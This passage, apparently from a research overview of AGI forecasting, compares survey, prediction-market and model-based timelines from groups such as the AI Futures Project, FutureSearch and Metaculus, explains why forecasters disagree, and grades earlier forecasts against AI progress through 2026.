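The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These dates are earlier than unconditional forecasts would be because they assume that the panel will agree on AGI this century. Including the 20% chance that it will not, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065 (0.8 × 75%), which would put their unconditional median in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

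The definition is close to that of TED-AI, but parts of it are stricter. The date could come later if a company kept its best AI to itself, if AI lagged in one occupation, or if the panel were slow to agree. Someone who expects gradual progress could add many years for these delays, but Kokotajlo would add few because he expects superintelligence soon after AGI. His AGI median at the time was about mid-2029, more than 20 years before the experts' date, so most of that gap must be a real disagreement about AI.

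A separate pilot study suggests one reason the dates differ. Participants estimated the chance that AI progress in the next few years would compress the six years of advances from 2018 to 2024 into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Estimates rose to 18% if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, which must refer to the superforecasters, since the experts' median was already higher. Many people who give late dates evidently doubt the acceleration that the AI Futures Project's early dates depend on.

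The panel's shorter-term forecasts are hard to reconcile with one another. METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. But the experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only one and a quarter doublings, so progress would have to slow suddenly to one doubling every two and a half years or longer. At the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo was using that April, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027. Superforecasters expected it to reach eight hours in 2028, and the public expected 2037.

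The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but such an abrupt one suggests that many of them answered each question separately.

#### What changed since summer 2025

The question the panel answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 was about AI's impact by 2040, not the date of AGI. Panelists placed AI on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale for ranking technologies, which has credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

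Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Over the same nine months, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI medians moved later and then earlier, ending within about a year of where they had started.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the first-round results, had to be corrected along with the full report because both misinterpreted the answers to one question. Panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios for 2030, but the institute presented their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. A panelist who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the others to call it rapid, should answer 20% for the rapid scenario despite giving it no chance of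 happening. titotal, who had criticized the AI 2027 model at length, also explained this error in detail.

Critics also complained that even the slowest scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, so panelists who expected less progress had no suitable option.

The 2026 AGI question avoids the first mistake because respondents estimate the chance that a majority will agree. But their answers still depend on what they expect others to believe, so someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks most colleagues will need five years to admit it should answer 2040.

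### Metaculus and the earlier superforecasts

Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, and its AGI question has drawn nearly 2,000. To count as AGI on this question, a single system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to identify it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, score highly on a broad test of knowledge, and solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews.

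80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict in one way and too loose in another. Robotics lags behind other AI, so the model car requirement could delay the date until long after AI can do remote jobs. But the test doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas, and an AI could pass it without being able to do most remote work. The Metaculus date could therefore be earlier or later than the arrival of AGI as Kokotajlo and Lifland define it.

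In 2020 the Metaculus median for AGI was 50 years away. By December 2024 it had fallen to 2031, a year earlier than Lifland's median at the time. By February 2026 it had risen to 2033, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2029. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians also moved later during 2025, by somewhat more. This agreement only mildly supports their revisions, because Metaculus users read the same news and can read the AI Futures Project's posts.

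Two older forecasts used the same definition as Metaculus. One came from a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts exchanged arguments about existential risks. The median forecast of 33 of the superforecasters was a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048. They made their last updates by October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out.

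In 2023 Samotsvety, a group of especially successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. The two groups' dates for a one-in-four chance are almost two decades apart. The release of ChatGPT explains some of the gap, since Samotsvety's own estimate was considerably later in 2022. Samotsvety's forecast is also not independent of *AI 2027*, because Lifland was one of the group's leaders.

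### Who answers, and what they know

To reach researchers with no special interest in AGI, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors, offered payment and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Around 15% took part, according to its *FAQ*.

Some people did not take the survey because of their views. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence declined because of the survey's framing. A tiny informal poll suggested that a tenth of those who did not answer might have had such objections, though AI Impacts doubts that the share is that high.

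*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. One measured bias has the opposite effect, because researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected human-level AI sooner. The wording of the questions probably matters more than either problem.

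Self-selection is much stronger on Metaculus, where people come to the AGI question because AI interests them, and stronger still at AI companies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

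Anthropic's employees know more than the public about what AI can do, and some have used models that nobody outside the company has seen. They also chose to work at a company founded on the expectation of powerful AI, and a survey can't separate these two influences. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found the same divide among specialists. It interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

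Technical knowledge and forecasting skill are different abilities. A researcher can publish excellent work on one type of algorithm without following trends across the field or having much practice at turning hunches into probabilities. Superforecasters have that practice, but they earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years. In 2022, superforecasters also made predictions about the growth of training compute that soon proved wrong.

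On the 2026 panel, AI experts and superforecasters gave dates for AGI just three years apart. Evidently, neither kind of expertise is enough to make someone expect AGI around 2030. Most people who do expect it then have spent years on the question, so they know things the others don't, but they are also disproportionately people who already took early AGI seriously. The superforecasters' caution has not made them more accurate lately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress by more than AI experts had.

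## Why do forecasters who share the same evidence disagree?

Forecasters disagree mostly about questions the evidence doesn't cover, such as how long AI will take to learn work whose quality is hard to check. They also differ in how much they trust their own forecasting models. Many who expect AGI much later doubt that automating AI research would soon lead to automating everything else.

In April 2025, three parties filled in the same benchmarks-and-gaps model, so we can compare their views entry by entry. Lifland and colleagues published these median estimates, measured in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

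| Gap | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch | FutureSearch minus Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 16 | 18 | 12.7 | −5.3 |
| Engineering complexity | 3 | 3 | 11 | +8.0 |
| Feedback loops | 3 | 6 | 18.3 | +12.3 |
| Parallel projects | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | +0.6 |
| Specialization | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | +0.7 |
| Cost and speed | 6 | 6.9 | 13.5 | +6.6 |
| Other | 3 | 5.5 | 14.7 | +9.2 |
| Sum of medians | 33 | 43 | 75 | +32 |

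FutureSearch's forecasters expected AI to manage month-long tasks sooner than Lifland did, but they thought it would then take far longer to learn to work without ready-made tests, handle huge codebases and overcome unforeseen obstacles. Those three steps add almost 30 months.

Lifland and Jurkovic differed by only ten months on the gaps. They differed by about as much on when AI would saturate RE-Bench, the model's starting point, because Lifland's interval extended more than four years beyond Jurkovic's.

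The sums show where the parties differ, but they are not the medians of the total. Those medians are probably higher, because the simulation allowed some gaps to be long while others were short.

FutureSearch's median for feedback loops in the table, 18.3 months, also doesn't match its interval of 1.7 to 58 months. The model treats every gap except the time horizon as a lognormal, whose median is the geometric mean of the two ends of its interval, so the median should be about 10 months. If the simulation used the intervals, FutureSearch's gaps add up to about 59 months, and its disagreement with Lifland over the gaps is half as large as it looks in the table. But their simulated dates were 37 months apart, so either the simulation used the higher figures or they also disagreed about something outside the table.

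### Why FutureSearch expected larger gaps

Schwarz called feedback his team's biggest crux. AI companies train their models with ratings from people or other models, or with automatic tests. He argued that if a task takes a person six months, people may need about that long to produce training examples or check the results, so it is hard to see how AI for such tasks could be developed much faster.

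Lifland had similar worries, but he reduced his estimate by 50% to 90% to account for what AI would already have learned from massive coding projects. Without that reduction, multiplying the midpoints of his ranges gives about 19 months, almost exactly FutureSearch's figure. So nearly all of their largest disagreement is over whether learning to do long tasks also teaches AI to work without feedback.

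Lifland and Jurkovic forecast AI's progress on complex codebases by extending a trend in the amount of code it could handle. Schwarz's team thought that changing 20,000 lines in a 500,000-line codebase was a different kind of task, which might need new training methods and artificial examples of good large changes.

The forecasters disagreed about cost because Lifland and Jurkovic relied on an estimate that the price of AI output was falling fiftyfold a year, while FutureSearch expected tenfold. A price drop that takes 6.9 months at the faster rate takes 11.7 months at the slower one, which accounts for most of the difference in that row. Schwarz's main candidate for an unforeseen obstacle was teamwork, since AI agents would have to divide up a project, choose an approach and combine their results.

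In 2026, Redwood Research published Greenblatt's finding that AI could often complete massive software tasks if the results were easy to check. Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, to a bit below 30%. Size and complexity therefore look like smaller obstacles than FutureSearch feared. The finding provides little evidence about feedback, because much research lacks such easy checks.

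### How far to trust the model

In April 2025, Lifland added about 18 months to his benchmarks-and-gaps result and FutureSearch added 22 months, so the adjustments hardly changed the difference between their forecasts.

Such adjustments made more difference between Kokotajlo and Lifland. In December 2025 Kokotajlo kept the new model's date for the automated coder, while Lifland added about a year and a half to it. That accounted for most of the two and a half years between their final medians. Lifland had added time in April too, partly because other models and rules of thumb mostly gave later dates, according to the AI Futures Project.

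A forecaster's reaction to an untrustworthy model depends on what they would believe without it. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of a milestone by 2030, and a forecaster who trusts it 70% would otherwise say 15%. The combined probability is:

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 15% = 39.5%

The median therefore moves past 2030. Kokotajlo's intuitive estimate was earlier than the model's, so trusting the model less would have moved his date earlier. The two men could agree on every flaw in the model and still adjust its result in opposite directions.

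Different starting points also explain why forecasters react differently to the same news. After a year of good but unspectacular progress such as 2025, someone who had given AGI by 2027 a 50% chance had reason to lower that estimate, while someone who had given it 10% might reasonably have raised theirs. Shared evidence brings such forecasters closer together, but they need a lot of it to agree.

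### Business, politics and the choice of milestone

Forecasters disagree partly because they expect companies and governments to act differently. The *AI 2027* forecast depends on at least one leading company devoting most of its resources to AI for its own use. FutureSearch doubted that many would, because OpenAI was then talking more about consumer revenue than about transformative AI.

FutureSearch also pointed out that slower progress gives the US government more time to intervene. So a forecaster who expects the technology later for technical reasons also has reason to allow for more political delay, which widens the gap between forecasts.

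The commercial objection looks weaker now because, at least in coding, a company doesn't have to choose between revenue and self-improvement. Wiblin (2026) explained in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that AI companies had worked harder on coding than on any other skill. Customers pay well for it, automatic checks make it easy to train, and it helps the companies automate their own research.

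Forecasters also use the same words for different events. Mowshowitz listed six possible endpoints for a "timeline", including a new capability, an effect on the physical world and the point after which people can no longer change course. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares 15 forecasters' estimates of when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Its author admits that this definition does not quite fit some of the forecasts.

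### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project mainly about what would follow AGI, and less about when it will arrive. They explained their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published 12 days after *AI 2027* came out. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They presented this as the median outcome and gave no probabilities.

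Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products, deciding to use them, and slowly reorganizing work around them. Each stage has its own maximum speed, so a sudden improvement in the methods doesn't produce a sudden change in society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that many limits on AI's power are outside the AI, and that an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

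In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a talk he gave in July, Narayanan applies this argument to self-improving AI. He takes seriously the possibility that companies will soon build AI that builds its successor. But he treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate kinds of progress, none of which implies another.

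One of his reasons was that new medical treatments need clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years. Another was that factories took 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to rearrange them around it. He also argued that self-improvement may make AI much faster and more efficient, since speed and efficiency are easy to measure, but that nobody knows how to test creativity well enough to train for it.

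Narayanan's team also measured reliability separately from ability. An AI that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any of them. A company can hardly hand over work to an AI unless its failures are predictable. Over about two years of models, accuracy rose greatly, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

Narayanan has held to this view as AI has taken over more research. In September 2026, he responded to Anthropic's chart of how much of its research work AI was doing. He expected that even complete automation of well-defined tasks would leave people with the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He cited the precedent of software teams whose AI already writes nearly all the code. These teams release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off.

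The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". The project expected AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become capable enough to overcome the limits they describe. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on adoption. It compares AI to smartphones and social media, which spread in years rather than decades, and objects that the surveys they use omit businesses that build AI into their own software.

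The AI Futures Project's reply is persuasive for limits that come from AI's lack of skill, because better AI might overcome problems such as unreliability or a lack of creativity. The reply is weaker for limits such as clinical trials, although better AI might reduce the need for them.

Most of Narayanan's arguments matter little for the date of AGI as the AI Futures Project defines it, because AI would meet that definition once it *could* do most remote jobs, even if companies took 20 years to adopt it. The exceptions are his doubts about AI's creativity and reliability, while his other arguments apply mainly to superintelligence and its effects. He even agrees that AGI is already here, if that means AI able to transform the economy once people have dealt with the other barriers.

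The two sides explained their positions together in November 2025, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The *AI 2027* team expected progress to be continuous but to accelerate sharply around the time AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is to that predicted acceleration.

### Erdil's case for twenty years

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil (2025) estimated a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, with a 30% chance that it happens within 10 years.

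He first estimated that remote work worldwide earns about $20 trillion a year and asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. His answer was seven to eight years if revenue kept doubling every year, because growing from $100 billion to $20 trillion takes between seven and eight doublings. Growth usually slows as an industry gets larger, and if each doubling took a quarter longer than the last, the same increase would take about 18 years. He noted that internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast.

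Only a sudden acceleration could make the date much earlier, and he doubted that software alone would cause one. Real research is messier than writing code, and companies need not only ideas but also data and computing power for experiments. He gave a 10% chance that, within a decade, AI progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months without much more computing power.

He also expected AI to lose much of its speed advantage on harder work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at jobs like online research. If that pattern continues, running enough AI to replace all remote workers will take an enormous number of chips.

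Erdil called his arguments against a software-driven acceleration "not very strong", and thought the acceleration was about as likely as not if those arguments were wrong. But he gave it only a 10% chance of happening by the end of the decade, which implies he was about 80% confident in his arguments, unless he thought the acceleration might come later. Someone who gave the same arguments a 50% chance of being right would put the chance of acceleration at 25%.

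Some later evidence goes against Erdil. Wiblin reported that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an eightfold annual rate in the first half of 2026. Erdil had expected the revenue earned per chip to stay flat or fall, but the price of renting Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026. Wiblin also cited a Redwood Research analysis, which found that AI costs about 3% as much as a person on METR's tasks and that this share had not risen as the tasks got longer. The trend that was Erdil's strongest evidence has since reversed, but his 20 years could still be right, because six months of very fast growth doesn't rule out a later slowdown and METR's tasks are cleaner than most remote work.

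His dates are also easy to misread because they refer to different milestones. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median for American economic growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060. His estimate for remote work was about 2045.

### How independent are the forecasters?

Similar dates are better evidence when people reach them independently, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters mostly didn't. Kokotajlo credited Lifland and Jurkovic's argument for his move to 2028, and he moved to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt. Lifland's 2021 median was roughly the same as that of Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI. Lifland thinks he may have moved to 2038 partly in response to a revision by Ajeya Cotra, and to 2035 partly because he spent time with people who had earlier dates.

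Listening to well-informed people is sensible, but it makes counting their opinions misleading. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ]

The November 2026 update had six authors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to 1.7 independent forecasters, and at 0.8 to only 1.2. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is very unlikely to be low among colleagues who share a model and talk often.

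Selection is a separate problem, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to make a career of forecasting it. Lifland once discounted their views for this reason. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, wrote that many people in AI safety and related communities had "coalesced around" the expectation of imminent superintelligence. He still thought it wrong to dismiss them, partly because some have impressive forecasting records. Selection is a good reason not to settle the question by counting how many of these people agree, but it doesn't show which of their arguments is mistaken.

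Forecasters have also tended to move in the same direction. In FutureSearch's comparison, Benjamin Todd was the only one whose date moved earlier during 2025, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier. Shared news would produce this pattern even if nobody copied anyone. But the author noticed he could guess the direction of his next revision, and a forecaster who can do that should already have revised.

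### The narrower spread of November 2026

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the automated coder were more than two years apart. By November 10, they and their co-authors all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

Evidence can bring every forecaster above 50% on a fast path to AGI only if it is strong or the forecasters start fairly close together. Suppose one person gives a fast path a 50% chance and another gives it 20%. If both then see evidence that is ten times as likely on a fast path as on a slow one, their probabilities rise to 91% and 71%. If the evidence is only three times as likely, they rise to 75% and 43%, and the two still disagree about which path is more probable.

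METR's report was the largest single reason the forecasters gave. The yearly rise in scores on Anthropic's index had grown from about 15 points to about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is a large change, but METR only guessed how much of it was due to AI, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. I would not call the public evidence ten times as likely on a fast path as on a slower one.

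Lifland and colleagues also interpreted the report together, using the same methods, several of them based on Anthropic's data, and the same estimate of the speedup due to AI. People outside the group didn't converge in the same way. Mowshowitz stayed below 50% for 2027, and Tadepalli ended up more doubtful than he had been just after the report. Some outsiders had changed their forecasts earlier, without relying on METR. In July, Wiblin already found fully automated AI research imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, about a year sooner than he had thought in January.

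Some of the narrowing is arithmetic. If one forecaster expects to wait twice as long as another, their dates are five years apart when the shorter wait is five years, but six months apart when it is six months. The authors still disagreed about AGI. Their estimates of the chance that it would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, so some had a median before 2028 and others had a later one.

The best explanation for the narrower spread is that a close group of forecasters interpreted real news in much the same way. That news is a reason to take 2027 seriously, but their agreement adds little to the evidence.

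### What observations could settle

Wiblin named four questions that divide people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from those who expect it in 15 to 25 years. He asked how broad an AI's skills must be before it can improve itself, whether current models lack some crucial ability, how much training on checkable tasks improves other skills, and whether a shortage of computing power would limit automated research.

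The disagreement about the effect of training on checkable tasks is another form of the April 2025 dispute about feedback, and it may be the easiest to test. Researchers have let AI run real shops, and it still does badly. Wiblin would change his mind considerably if AI-run shops began to compete with shops run by people. He regrets that no test can yet show whether AI is improving faster at messy work or at clean work.

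Data from inside AI companies could help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google with estimates of METR's time horizon. At 80% reliability, the METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If a 33-fold gap stays constant, real work lags by about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would mean a much longer lag. A few more rounds of such data should show whether he is right.

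The effect of computing power is harder to test in advance. Wiblin thought a company that replaced all its researchers with AI might progress only twice as fast, or 10 or 20 times as fast. Measuring how Anthropic's pace changes as AI takes over more of the work would narrow that range before any company replaces all its researchers.

The same measurements would partly test Narayanan's prediction that nothing will change suddenly as AI approaches 100% of well-defined tasks. But he also argues that true scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so he could accept a sharp rise in benchmark scores without changing his mind. His prediction that society will take decades to adapt can't be disproved soon unless the economy changes very fast.

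Erdil's forecast is more vulnerable to new evidence, because another few years of revenue growth without a slowdown would remove much of the support for it. The clearest test of the AI Futures Project's forecast is whether a superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027. That test won't show who was right if companies or governments deliberately slow development before then, as the project recommends.

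## Whose forecasts have been most accurate so far?

Nobody can score the AGI medians yet, because Kokotajlo's 2028 and Lifland's 2031 are still in the future. AGI will also arrive only once, so a good forecaster could still miss by years through bad luck. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts have no track record on AGI itself, which makes it hard to know how much to trust their confidence.

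However, forecasters also made predictions about benchmarks, revenue and the speed of research for dates that have now passed. *AI 2027* somewhat overestimated the pace of progress on these measures, and most other forecasts underestimated it.

### How the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared 15 of the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened. They expressed the results as a *pace*, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The simplest way to calculate one is:

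pace = months the scenario allowed for a change / months the change really took

For example, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion by June, two months later, but OpenAI took six months to reach that figure. By this simple count, OpenAI's valuation grew at one-third of the scenario's pace.

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
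|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's head start over its American rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the forecasters put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. But they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, which had been far off, so the higher figure doesn't simply mean that AI had sped up.

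The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. After METR's trial with programmers, the AI Futures Project decided that AI had helped less in early 2025 than it had thought, so its estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for the beginning. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of its forecasters told a critic that this change of mind explained most of the low score. The project said it was very uncertain about the speedup and wished it had better data. This is a serious gap because the scenario's later events depend on the speedup.

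In August the authors said their biggest error was predicting that public concern about AI would rise, because the survey they had chosen showed no increase. In the scenario, the Chinese government also merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but nothing similar seems to have happened.

The story itself is harder to grade. Schwarz said in FutureSearch's review that he couldn't measure how many details were right or how close they were. In one good match, the scenario's AI became a capable hacker as a side effect of learning to code, which is how Anthropic's security researchers explained the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. The scenario placed this in late 2025, a few months too early.

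### From a pace to a date

The forecasters convert a pace into a date by dividing the scenario's time intervals by that pace. They treated its takeoff as lasting through 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At a pace of 65%, the takeoff would start 21 / 0.65 = 32 months after publication and end after 33 / 0.65 = 51 months.

| Pace | AI automates coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
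| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

In February the authors expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so they moved the 65% takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The scenario placed its superhuman coder 23 months after publication, so by the same arithmetic, each median from April 2025 implies an average pace of progress.

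| Forecaster | Median for the superhuman coder | Months after publication | Implied pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Early 2028 | 34 | 68% |
| Jurkovic | 2028 | 39 | 59% |
| Lifland | 2030 | 63 | 37% |
| FutureSearch | November 2033 | 103 | 22% |

So a result that looks bad for *AI 2027* fits Kokotajlo's median quite well, and suggests that Lifland and FutureSearch underestimated the pace of progress. It is weaker evidence against those two than the table implies, because Lifland expected growth in computing power to slow after a few years, and FutureSearch expected the hardest problems to come late. Progress could be fast early on and their longer timelines could still be right.

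### Authors marking their own work

Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the predictions, the measures and the method of averaging. They averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less central. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A grader using the same data could therefore date the start of the takeoff anywhere from May 2027 to April 2028.

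They could also compare METR's time horizons with either of two forecasts. The horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical April 2025 model run that matched the scenario's pace, but only 0.66 times as fast as the faulty curve on the scenario's website.

The self-assessment shows little sign of leniency, since its headline figure used the harsher average. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, was more favorable and put progress about one month behind the scenario. Six months after the scenario's publication, a one-month lag would mean progress at roughly 83% of the predicted pace.

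Forecasts are better graded by someone other than the forecaster, using rules set in advance. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) did this for *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted AGI by 2027. It rated three major predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four were undecided or too early to grade. It also stated what evidence would reverse each verdict.

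### Superforecasters, experts and enthusiasts

The longest record comes from the 2022 tournament on existential risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
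| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by much more. But over all 38 questions that could be settled by then, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may be more optimistic about technology in their own fields, which would have made their AI forecasts more accurate.

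Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend.

In a second test, covering 2025, Epoch AI reported on the forecasts of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of the year were very close on two benchmarks. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best AI score was 40.7%. They predicted 1.1 on RE-Bench, and the best score was 1.13. Their forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified, at 88% instead of 81%, and too low on a cybersecurity test, at 62% instead of 82%.

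The 421 forecasters did worst on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the real figure was $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Several of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he had joined in August 2025.

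| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most panelists), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
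| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were too low, but they were higher than most on the panel, so many other panelists missed by even more. He had not expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. He thinks his main mistake was to forecast a pace between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one since, when the faster one continued.

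In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, but even it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

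The ranking doesn't hold for every question, since superforecasters underestimated progress on time horizons slightly less than the experts did. The panel's error on that measure was also worse than it looks, because the Forecasting Research Institute collected the forecasts after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. METR published that model's horizon, 3 hours and 6 minutes, on May 8, and panelists had expected horizons to be roughly that long by the end of the year.

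Todd judges that whatever company leaders expected in six months happened in six to 18. A prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fits this fairly well. In March 2025 he expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months. When he later said this had come true at Anthropic, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disagreed, estimating that AI wrote about half of the code the company was actually adding to its software. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list that grades public forecasts, also marked him wrong. The technology blog Daring Fireball had saved the prediction expecting to mock it, but a year after he made it, the blog's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged that 90% might well be true by then.

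Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. But Todd may prove too optimistic about revenue, since his median forecast for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

AI researchers have not always underestimated the pace of progress either. In 2016, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing high school essays and folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed these forecasts after ChatGPT's release and found that, taken together, they had been about right.

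### The mathematics forecasts

The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, their median estimate was about 2054.

The expert panel was more optimistic in 2025. Murphy and colleagues reported a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

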